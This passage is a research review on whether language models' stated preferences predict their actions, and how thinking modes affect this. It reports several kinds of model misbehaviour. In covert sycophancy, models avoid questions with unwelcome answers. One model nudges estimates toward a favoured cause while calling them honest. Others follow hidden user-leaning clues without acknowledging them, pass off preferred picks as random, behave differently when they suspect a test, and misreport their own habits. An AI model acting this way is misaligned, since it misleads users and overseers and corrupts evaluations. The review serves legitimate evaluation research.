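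Unlike these comparisons, *When Protection Overrides Consequences* (2026) varied how much the models reasoned. It gave eight models the same 285 prompts at different thinking settings and measured how often they put protecting a particular subject ahead of comparing the physical consequences. Several models did this less often with more thinking, but no steady trend held for all eight. No action followed the choices, so the result can't show which setting better predicts what a model does.

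Games are a little closer to action, because a move affects later rounds. In *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models*, Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts (2026) had models play three games in which private gain conflicts with the good of the group. They also gave the models 15 standard tests of how much a player cares about its own payoff, other players' payoffs, inequality and the environment.

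Preferences estimated from the tests didn't consistently predict play, but models of behaviour fitted to one game did help predict play in the others. Abels and colleagues estimated the players' values together with their decision habits, such as looking only one step ahead or repeating the last move, so that a short-sighted player wouldn't automatically count as selfish. Their result resembles that of the human experiments with puzzles, in which a rating predicted an action best when the same considerations influenced both. But the researchers had assigned the language models 24 different personas, so the preferences came partly from instructions.

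### Tasks that the model has to perform

Wang and colleagues made 20 models from ten providers name an option and then act on it, in three experiments:

- In the first, the model chose between a shorter and a longer version of the same task, such as converting 20 or 40 temperatures. Three kinds of task were tedious (converting temperatures, converting numbers to Roman numerals, alphabetising) and three were creative (crossword clues, metaphors, joke expansions of acronyms).
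- The next used 900 pairs of questions, mostly from the website Quora. The researchers added 20 "leisure" questions, which they had worked out backwards from essays that models wrote when free to write about anything.
- The last used 720 pairs of professional tasks from GDPval, a collection of realistic work from 44 occupations. The model chose one and began it.

Models generally took the short version more often when the task was tedious than when it was creative. Nearly all of them preferred the leisure questions to every other type, and they avoided requests for recommendations and ethical judgements. Among the professional tasks, scientific and technical work ranked highest and real estate lowest. The models' rankings were more similar for types of question (a median rank correlation of 0.79) than for sectors of work (0.53).

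They also avoided questions to which an honest answer would be unwelcome, which Wang and colleagues call covert sycophancy. The effect was −310 Elo points. Elo rescales Bradley–Terry scores so that an option with a lead of D points wins with probability

1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400))

A question with a highly unwelcome answer would therefore lose to an otherwise similar one about 86% of the time.

The study includes thinking and non-thinking models but doesn't test any model both with and without thinking. Nine always reasoned, nine ran without reasoning, and two set their own amount of reasoning. More capable models had a stronger aversion to tedium among both the thinking and non-thinking models, though the trend was not statistically significant among the non-thinking ones. The more capable thinking models avoided long tedious tasks and sought out long creative ones, while the more capable non-thinking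 models mainly avoided the tedious ones.

Position bias differed more clearly. On the Quora questions, it averaged 94 Elo points in models that could think and 230 in those that couldn't. On the professional tasks, the averages were 101 and 417. With biases of that size, a model choosing between two equally attractive professional tasks would pick the one in the favoured position 64% of the time if it could think and 92% if it couldn't. Wang and colleagues suggest that thinking lets a model consider both options more fully.

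That may be right, but the models that could think were also more capable, averaging about 42 on the index the researchers used, compared with 26 for the others. In *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, asking small models to explain themselves before choosing mostly made the bias worse.

Making a model perform the task it chose gives the choice a consequence, but doesn't by itself test a prediction. A model told to carry out its choice will almost certainly start on B if it has written "B" on the first line. To find out whether a questionnaire predicts such choices, a researcher has to give the questionnaire separately.

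*Motivation in Large Language Models* (2026) had models rate their motivation for each task in one session, then choose between two tasks and carry one out in another. The larger the gap between the ratings, the more likely a model was to choose the task it had rated higher. When a model chose the same task both times, it had rated that task 12 points higher on average. This is the most encouraging result for stated preferences, although both the rating and the choice were replies to a question about tasks.

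Developers also run tests of this kind. Anthropic has reported task preferences in its system cards, which describe a model's tests and risks, for Claude 4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Mythos. According to Wang and colleagues, these tests cover only Claude models, on five dimensions: harmlessness, helpfulness, difficulty, agency and urgency. The results could help show whether a new version of Claude chooses differently from the last. They would help forecast Claude's behavior in ordinary work only if the same preferences influenced it when a user simply assigned the task.

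### Conduct when nobody poses a choice

The study closest to this question is *When Do LLM Preferences Predict Downstream Behavior?* by Slama, Souly and colleagues (2026) at the UK AI Security Institute. It measured how five frontier models ranked 72 possible recipients of donations. In separate queries, it recorded how the models advised users and how well they performed on tasks where success would supposedly earn money for one of the recipients. The study kept the models' reasoning to a minimum, partly "to measure automatic rather than deliberated responses".

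| What the researchers recorded | Relation to the model's preferences |
|---|---|
| Which of two recipients the model told a user to support | Correlations of 0.94 to 0.98 |
| How it divided $100,000 among recipients | Correlations of 0.80 to 0.91 |
| Refusals to give donation advice | More for less-preferred recipients in all five models |
| Accuracy on yes-or-no reading questions | Better for preferred recipients in two models, worse in one, no relation in two |
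| Success at research and cybersecurity tasks with tools | No significant relation in any model |

Stated preferences correlated strongly with advice, but the questions used to measure the two were almost the same. Slama and colleagues measured preferences by asking which recipient had the most positive impact on the world, and behaviour by having a user who had won some money ask which recipient to give it to. Most people would expect a model to answer these alike, whether or not it had anything worth calling a preference. The refusals are more interesting because nobody had asked the models to treat the recipients differently.

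The effects on task performance were tiny or absent. Slama and colleagues found differences in reading accuracy of less than one percentage point. For the tasks with tools, they tested only each model's five favourite and five least favourite recipients, running each task five times per recipient, and they warn that they could have missed small effects.

*When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (Zhou and Ackerman, 2026) tested whether models' preferences affect the quality of their writing. Seven models first chose between outcomes such as saving the lives of people from different countries. A single ranking for each model and topic predicted 94.4% of held-out choices, so the preferences were highly coherent. The models then wrote essays, grant abstracts, incident reports and translations for an imaginary competition. If a piece won, a sponsor would pay for either an outcome the model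 ranked high or one it ranked low. Other models judged the pieces in pairs without knowing which outcome was tied to each piece.

The piece written for the preferred outcome won 51.2% of the time, and the 95% interval (48.7% to 53.6%) includes the 50% expected by chance. Telling the models how important it was to do well produced the better piece 76.8% of the time, so they had room to improve and the judges could detect the improvement. The models could also respond to what the prize would fund, since pieces written for a harmful cause won 40.5% of the time against pieces written with no sponsor.

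Both outcomes in a pair were often good, since saving lives in a less favoured country is still saving lives. That can't fully explain the result, because a favourite outcome didn't produce better work than no outcome at all. A model can therefore rank outcomes very consistently without working harder for the ones at the top, though the rankings might still affect what an agent does when it has to choose between those outcomes.

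Models' answers about their working habits can also differ greatly from their behavior. *AgentHabit* (2026) gave 14 models multiple-choice questions about their habits and compared the answers with their behavior on everyday tasks. The table shows the share of answers that named each habit and how often the models showed it.

| Habit | Share of answers naming it | Observed frequency |
|---|---|---|
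| Produces complete, usable work | 97.9% | 57.0% |
| Asks the user questions in both phases of a task | 91.4% | 15.9% |
| Gives a qualified conclusion | 100% | 31.3% |
| Points out conflicting requirements and offers an alternative | 100% | 42.8% |
| Openly admits a mistake when correcting it | 96.4% | 22.9% |

The gap between the columns exaggerates the error somewhat, because a model that must pick one label may correctly name its most common habit even if it shows that habit only 40% of the time. But all 14 models reported openly admitting mistakes more often than any other habit, and it was the most common observed habit in only one of them. *AgentHabit* suggests that some of these answers reflect norms about what a good assistant should do.

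Better questions may not be enough to make self-reports match behaviour. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) replaced human personality tests with 300 items about things language models do, such as refusing too much or agreeing with users to please them. Self-reports matched behaviour on only one factor, verbosity.

Wang and colleagues also observed what models did when they could choose freely. The 20 models wrote 400 essays on topics of their choice, and an automated annotator classified 84% of them as contemplative. Their choices differed more when they had a terminal and web access. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro often made mathematical visualisations, while GPT-5.4 read astronomy news. A preference for contemplative essays would have poorly predicted how these models used a terminal.

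### Acting without justification and acting without reasoning

Whether the prompt asks for reasons and whether the model reasons before it chooses are separate variables, and all four combinations occur. People don't usually ask an agent to justify its actions as it works, but with thinking on, it may still write several hundred tokens of reasoning before each command. A quick, unexplained answer is therefore not necessarily the best guide to what such an agent will do.

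| | Nobody asks for reasons | The prompt asks for reasons |
|---|---|---|
| The model chooses directly | Thinking is off and the reply is a single letter | Thinking is off, and the model gives the letter and then explains it |
| The model reasons first | An agent with thinking on picks its next command | The model explains and then gives the letter |

Even the wording of a prompt doesn't show which row a study belongs in. Wang and colleagues required every model to name its choice on the first line of its response. The nine models without reasoning therefore answered directly, while the nine that always reason had done so before writing that line. *Strangers to Themselves* (2026) asks models how often they would take some action and tells them to reply with a percentage "and nothing else". That instruction limits the reply, but a model with thinking on can still reason before giving the number.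 Models may also keep thinking when told not to, as the title of *Thinking Inertia* indicates.

The experiments on human tastes mostly varied whether people were asked for reasons, and people's ratings predicted their behaviour better when they weren't asked. By analogy, a researcher predicting how an agent will act when nobody will question it might avoid asking the model to justify its choices. That isn't a reason to turn thinking off, because if the agent will reason at work, a test without thinking is less like the situation it is supposed to predict. In the grid game that Okcu and colleagues studied, giving the model reasoning from another step often changed where it went.

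The study by Slama and colleagues may contain such a mismatch. They kept reasoning to a minimum, but for the tasks with tools they used a ReAct agent, in which a model usually writes thoughts between its actions. If the models did so here, the study compared direct preferences with behavior that involved written reasoning. The lack of a relation would then not show whether reasoned preferences predict that behavior any better.

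### The missing comparison

A limited search of the literature up to October 2026 found no study that elicits preferences from one model with thinking off and on, then checks how well each set predicts its later actions. Separate studies have done parts of this. Madur switched thinking on and off but recorded only verdicts. Halimeh and colleagues did the same with shopping agents and recorded purchases, but they tested nudges rather than earlier stated preferences. Slama and colleagues recorded both preferences and later actions, but minimised reasoning throughout.

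Ajayi and colleagues found that GPT-5.4's choices became more coherent with thinking on, but greater coherence doesn't show that those choices better predict what the model does. The models that Zhou and Ackerman tested had very coherent preferences, and these made no detectable difference to the models' work.

The office queue would supply the missing outcome. Suppose the model takes the metaphors first in a share q of many queues, and a researcher had forecast p. If each outcome counts as 1 for the metaphors and 0 for the surnames, the average squared error of the forecast, called the Brier score, is

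(p − q)² + q(1 − q)

Only the first term depends on the forecast, so the direct condition has the lower, and so better, score when q is above 0.575, the midpoint between the direct forecast of 0.80 and the reasoned forecast of 0.35. If the model takes the metaphors first 60% of the time, the direct forecast scores 0.28 and the reasoned one about 0.30. At 50%, they score 0.34 and about 0.27.

The test would need many pairs of jobs, because either condition could do better on a single pair by luck. It would also need a measure of rank agreement. If reasoning only pushes choice probabilities further from 50%, both conditions rank the tasks in the same order and predict equally well which of two jobs the agent will take more often. One condition could still get a better Brier score, because the score penalises a forecast of 0.88 when the agent takes the job only 60% of the time.

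The agent would have to work through some queues with thinking off and others with thinking on, since preferences elicited in one mode might best predict conduct in that mode. The human evidence about matching considerations makes that plausible, but preferences elicited with thinking on could still fail to predict conduct with thinking on, because the model may reason about different things. When asked which task it prefers, it may reason about which is more interesting, but when it has a queue to clear before the end of the day, it may reason about deadlines and do the surnames first because they are quick.

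## How the analogy leads a preference evaluation astray

Suppose a company wants to use a model as an office agent that will run with thinking on, pick jobs from a queue and never have to justify its choices. Before launch, an evaluator tries to find out whether it will put off tedious work. She writes 100 pairs of jobs, each with one tedious and one creative option, and asks about every pair 20 times in each of two conditions. In one, thinking is off and the model may reply only with a letter. In the other, thinking is on and the prompt asks the model to explain its choice. The model chooses the creative jobs much more often when thinking is off. In a typical pair, it chooses the metaphors over the surnames at a rate of 0.80 with thinking off and 0.35 with thinking on.

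Nothing so far describes the queue itself. One can use the analogy to draw several quick inferences about the queue from the win rates, but some of them give opposite forecasts.

### The unguarded answer

The evaluator might conclude that the direct answers are the candid ones because the model had no time to guard itself. She would then predict that the agent will neglect the surnames.

There is a serious argument for this. To hide a preference, a model has to notice that it is unwelcome and find a more acceptable answer. If that takes more dependent steps than one forward pass allows, the model can do it in written reasoning but not in a single-letter answer. In *Value Leakage*, for example, Betley, Treutlein and colleagues (2026) asked models to estimate quantities such as the number of spots on all living giraffes, and added that a good or a bad cause would receive a donation depending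 on whether the estimate exceeded a threshold. In one trial, the good cause would benefit only if the estimate stayed below 40 million. Claude Opus 4.6 first estimated 54 million, then lowered this to 48, 41 and finally 36 million. The summary of its reasoning described these as honest estimates throughout. A model that had to name a number at once might still be biased, but it couldn't lower its estimate in steps like this.

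A model can give a guarded answer without reasoning first, although the argument assumes that guarding always takes time. Training affects the first token of a reply as well as the five-hundredth, so a model can learn to give an acceptable answer immediately, just as it can learn to open with a refusal. It may also have reason to be guarded before it writes anything. Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, trained probes on six open models to tell benchmark questions from ordinary conversations. At the last token of the prompt, the position that produces the first token of a direct answer, the probe for each model's best layer had an AUROC above 0.7. This information is present before any reasoning, but the models may not use it when they choose.

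### The considered answer

A colleague might trust the 0.35 instead, because the model weighed both jobs before choosing. That figure is no better founded as a forecast, but it can be defended on other grounds. People hold each other to what they would stand by after thinking, and treat it as a lapse when someone acts otherwise. Juliet, the professor who is surprised by a clever remark from a Black student, can be criticised in terms she accepts, because others can judge her surprise by her own considered view.

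A developer could treat a model in the same way. If the model concludes, after considering the arguments, that the dull job with the nearer deadline should come first, an agent that always starts with the metaphors fails by a standard the model endorses. A one-letter answer can't serve as such a standard because it gives no reasons to examine. This matters most for a model that advises people or makes decisions others can appeal.

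This is a good reason to collect reasoned answers, but it means they record what the model endorses and may not predict what the agent will do.

It also requires more of those answers than one round of reasoning provides. A verdict the model can be held to should stay the same when the question is reworded and when the model is given a good argument for the other side. The verdict in this example was hardly settled even without those changes, since the model chose the surnames in 13 trials and the metaphors in 7.

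Asking the model whether it stands by its choice won't settle the matter either. *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism* (2025) found that a model tended to stick with an earlier answer when it could see that the answer was its own. The tendency disappeared when the researchers told the model that the same kind of answer came from another model. Some apparent endorsement may therefore occur only because the model can see that it made the choice, so the evaluator would do better to hide the choice or attribute it to another source.

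### Coherent choices

Suppose the reasoned choices also contain fewer cycles and change less when the evaluator rewords the questions. She may take this as a sign that they are closer to the truth. She is partly right, because an inconsistent measure can't closely match anything else. If she knew nothing more about the two sets of answers, she would do better to trust the coherent set.

Choices can be coherent for reasons that have nothing to do with the work. A model that always picked the job with the shorter description would never produce a cycle, but its answers would be useless for predicting how it handles a queue of jobs. Reasoning can also make a choice both more stable and more objectionable. In the hiring and stereotype questions of Marcuzzi and colleagues, models that reasoned before comparing two people gave more consistent answers across rewordings, but those answers were further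 from equal treatment. An evaluator would have to examine the hiring decisions of an employer's agent to learn whether it discriminates in the same way, because coherence can't show this.

### The switch and the request

The evaluator tests one set of weights in both conditions, which avoids the main flaw of comparisons between separate models. Any difference she finds must come from the set-up. But she changed the thinking mode, the reply format and the request for an explanation together, so she can't tell which change caused the difference. The ladder test by Ajayi and colleagues has the same problem.

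Even with a fixed prompt, switching thinking on or off doesn't fully isolate its effect. Madur kept the prompt fixed, but the providers' settings still differed. Anthropic's extended thinking didn't allow a temperature of zero, so Claude ran at its default temperature while Gemini, DeepSeek and Qwen ran at zero. Madur had to exclude Gemini 3.1 Pro because its lowest setting still involves some thinking. How a model responds with thinking off also depends on its training. In Wang and colleagues' study of hybrid thinking, a different training recipe cut the average reply with thinking off from 1,085 to 585 tokens on MATH-500.

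Many models have several levels of thinking effort, so a comparison of two settings can miss what happens between them. *When Protection Overrides Consequences* measured how often models put protecting a subject first. A MiniMax model did so slightly more often at low effort than with thinking disabled, although thinking otherwise shifted its choices in the opposite direction. In Sol, another of the models, the rate rose between the "high" and "xhigh" settings.

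The evaluator also treated her request for an explanation as part of the deliberation. This is an understandable shortcut, because older models usually wrote out their reasoning only when the prompt asked for it. But "Explain your choice" could be a request to justify the choice, which means defending it, or merely to communicate the reasoning behind it. *Replicating Human Motivated Reasoning Studies with LLMs* (2026) draws this distinction, following the psychologist Philip Tetlock.

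The position of the explanation matters as well. In the housing study by Cai and colleagues, these shares of answers differed from the answers that the same model gave without any explanation:

| Model | Explanation after the choice | Explanation before the choice |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 3.6% | 20.6% |
| Phi-4 | 20.6% | 29.7% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 1.4% | 35.3% |

For Qwen and Gemma, the request hardly mattered unless the explanation came first. Their low figures also limit how much of the change could be sampling noise, because two very noisy sets of answers wouldn't agree 98.6% of the time. Phi-4's 20.6% is harder to interpret, since either the request or noise could have produced it. None of these models used a thinking mode, so the table can't show what a request for reasons adds when a model already reasons before it answers. The evaluator's two conditions can't show this either,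 because neither tests a model that reasons without being asked to explain, as her agent will.

### When the question looks like a test

Asking a model for reasons may also signal that it is being tested. Researchers constantly ask models to pick option A or option B and explain why, but office workers seldom ask an agent to do this. If a model has learned this difference from its training text, that signal might change its choice.

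Researchers have evidence for parts of this chain. In *Evaluation Awareness Shifts from Format to Context with Model Scale*, Singh and Chaudhary (2026) asked six small models whether prompts came from an evaluation or from real use, and how they could tell. In models with fewer than 5 billion parameters, over 90% of the reasons concerned surface features such as multiple-choice options or artificial names. In the larger models, this share fell to about 60%, and about 35% of the reasons concerned the question's apparent purpose or benchmarks the model remembered. These are the models' own explanations, so they may not identify what led to their answers.

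Baek, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophancy Towards Researchers Drives Performative Misalignment*, varied the writing style instead. Models were 13 to 27 percentage points more likely to say they were in an evaluation when the text was in the style of an AI researcher than when it was in the style of an ordinary user. Even with a system prompt saying that the model was helping a real user, the thinking variants of three models reported an evaluation 9 to 31 points more often than the non-thinking variants. Differences in training may account for part of this gap, since the variants are separate models rather than one model with thinking turned on or off.

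If thinking itself makes the model more likely to treat a prompt as a test, the evaluator's conditions differ in that likelihood as well as in how much the model reasons.

None of these experiments compared prompts that ask for reasons with prompts that don't, so it remains a plausible guess that asking affects whether a model suspects a test. It is also unknown which way any effect on the choice would go. A model that recognises a test might choose the more dutiful job. It might instead show a marked dislike of surnames, since Baek and colleagues propose that models sometimes give researchers the striking behaviour they seem to be looking for.

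Reading the model's reasoning won't rule this out. Heidari and colleagues had GPT-5.4 look for signs of test awareness in responses to 1,000 prompts from an honesty benchmark. It found none in at least 93.9% of each model's responses, although the probes could distinguish such prompts from ordinary conversation. The probes may have detected only the benchmark's format. *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* (2026) raises this objection and separates test awareness from sensitivity to format by putting test questions and ordinary requests into both rigid and casual formats. If the A-or-B format changes the model's choice, the evaluator's result won't carry over to a queue, whatever the model has inferred about her purpose.

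### What the stated reasons leave out

The explanations she collected may not show why the win rate moved, because stated reasons can omit what made the difference. Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models*. They gave 15 open models questions with two defensible sides, such as how a county board should vote on resettling Afghan refugees, along with a clue about which answer the user would like to hear. Some clues were plain summaries of the user's leaning, while others were raw emails, notes or browsing histories from which the model had to infer it. The clue appeared either in the user's message or in a tool's output.

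Gema and colleagues then looked for answers that took the user's side although the reasoning never recorded a decision to suit the user. Their share of all the answers is

F × (1 − R)

where F is the share of answers that follow the clue and R is the share of those whose reasoning records the decision. If half the answers follow the clue and 60% of these record it, then 0.5 × 0.4 = 20% of all answers follow it without acknowledgement.

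Across the models, 43% to 58% of answers followed the clue, depending on its form and where it appeared. All 15 models acknowledged the decision to follow it less often in their reasoning when the clue came from a tool or when they had to infer the leaning. Models followed the clue without acknowledging it 3 to 21 percentage points more often when it came from a tool than when it was in the user's message.

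An answer can agree with a clue that had no influence on it, so these figures may overstate the influence. To limit this, Gema and colleagues counted only questions on which the model took no firm side when it had no clue. Their measure also depends on a judge model to identify whether the reasoning acknowledges the clue. A second judge found acknowledgements more often in every model, but the main pattern was the same.

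Asking models for fuller reasons did not reliably fix the problem. An instruction to attribute all relevant information to its source narrowed the gap between tools and user messages in seven models and widened it in four. In four of the seven models where the gap narrowed, this was mainly because unacknowledged following became more common with user messages. Telling the models that a monitor would review their reasoning changed the gap by at most 7 points. More reasoning lowered GPT-OSS-120B's rate of unacknowledged following by 5 to 12 points between medium and high effort, but made no clear difference in DeepSeek V4 Pro.

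An office agent would come across such clues all the time. If an email in its files shows that the manager cares about tidy records, the agent might do the surnames first for that reason but say it did so because they were quick. The evaluator's questionnaire doesn't mention a manager, so it couldn't reveal the influence, and the agent's explanation wouldn't either.

Changing the suspected cause of a choice and seeing whether the choice changes is a better test than asking the model why it chose. Betley and colleagues did something similar. They recorded which leisure activities a model preferred, then asked it in a separate conversation to pick one of two at random for a user. GPT models, Gemini models and some Claude models more often picked the activities they preferred, but mostly presented their picks as random.

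### A design with twelve cells

The evaluator can vary the parts of her set-up separately instead of using the two systems. Thinking is either off or on. The prompt asks for no reasons, reasons before the choice, or reasons after it. The choice is either hypothetical or one the model has to carry out by doing the job it names. That makes 2 × 3 × 2 = 12 combinations. Each row of this table covers two of them, one hypothetical and one performed.

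| Thinking | Reasons request | What the model writes before choosing |
|---|---|---|
| Off | None | Nothing |
| Off | After the choice | Nothing |
| Off | Before the choice | An explanation for the reader |
| On | None | Reasoning |
| On | After the choice | Reasoning, which may anticipate the explanation |
| On | Before the choice | Reasoning, then an explanation for the reader |

As in the housing study, comparing the top two rows isolates the effect of the request, and comparing the second row with the third shows the effect of putting the explanation first. The third and fourth rows both put text before the choice, but only the third requires that text to defend the choice to someone. In the performed cells, the prompt has to mention the work before the model chooses, or the consequence can't affect the choice.

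The evaluator should keep everything else the same, including the temperature, the reply format and the wording of the options, and show each pair equally often in both orders. She should require the letter as the first token to make sure the top two rows contain direct answers. She should also record how many tokens the model writes in every cell.

The evaluator measures the outcome in a separate trial in the intended setting. The agent works through realistic queues with thinking on and no request for reasons, and she records how often it takes the creative job in each pair first. She then correlates these frequencies with the win rates from each cell across the 100 pairs. The cell most like the queue, with thinking on, no request for reasons and real work, is the most likely to correlate best, but a cell that is cheaper to run could do better. If the company later runs the agent with thinking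 off, she will need new queues, and a different cell may correlate best.

With 12 cells, one may score best by luck. She can guard against this by choosing the best cell on half of the pairs and testing it on the other half. She should also compare it with a simple rule such as "the agent does the shorter job first". If the rule predicts the queue equally well, asking the model about its preferences has not improved the prediction.

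### Correcting for noise

A noisy questionnaire can predict badly even when it measures the right thing. To allow for this, the evaluator needs to know the reliability of each measure, which is the share of the variation in its scores that comes from stable differences between the pairs rather than chance. She can estimate it by giving two equivalent but differently worded versions of the questionnaire and correlating their scores. Repeating one prompt at a temperature of zero would make the reliability look nearly perfect, because the effects of its particular wording would repeat too.

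A standard correction from psychology then estimates what the correlation would be without the noise:

corrected correlation = raw correlation / √(reliability of the answers × reliability of the actions)

Suppose the shares from the queues have a reliability of 0.81. The direct answers have a reliability of 0.64 and the reasoned answers 0.90.

| | Raw correlation with action | Calculation | Corrected correlation |
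|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answers | 0.60 | 0.60 / √(0.64 × 0.81) | 0.83 |
| Reasoned answers | 0.64 | 0.64 / √(0.90 × 0.81) | 0.75 |

The reasoned answers predict better before the correction, and the direct answers predict better after it. An evaluator who has to forecast the agent's behaviour from the answers she already has should use the reasoned ones, because the direct answers she has still contain the noise. If she is deciding which questionnaire is worth improving, she should use the corrected figures, because they estimate how closely the dispositions behind the answers are related to the disposition behind the actions.

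With more trials, the advantage of the direct answers would show in the raw correlations. If chance errors are independent, doubling the number of trials raises a reliability of r to 2r / (1 + r). Reliability would rise from 0.64 to 0.78 for the direct answers and from 0.90 to 0.95 for the reasoned ones, and both raw correlations would be about 0.66. With ten times the original number of trials, the correlation would be 0.73 for the direct answers and 0.67 for the reasoned ones. Direct answers need only one token each, so the extra trials would take little compute.

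The correction can mislead if the errors in the two measures are related. For instance, if the creative job comes first in only some pairs, and the questionnaire and the queue list each pair in the same order, a position bias will raise the correlation between the two measures, and the correction will inflate it further. The estimates are also imprecise. With 100 pairs, the 95% interval around a raw correlation of 0.60 runs from about 0.46 to 0.71, which includes 0.64. After correction it runs from about 0.64 to 0.99, even if the evaluator knows both reliabilities exactly. She would need many more pairs to tell which condition predicts the queue better.
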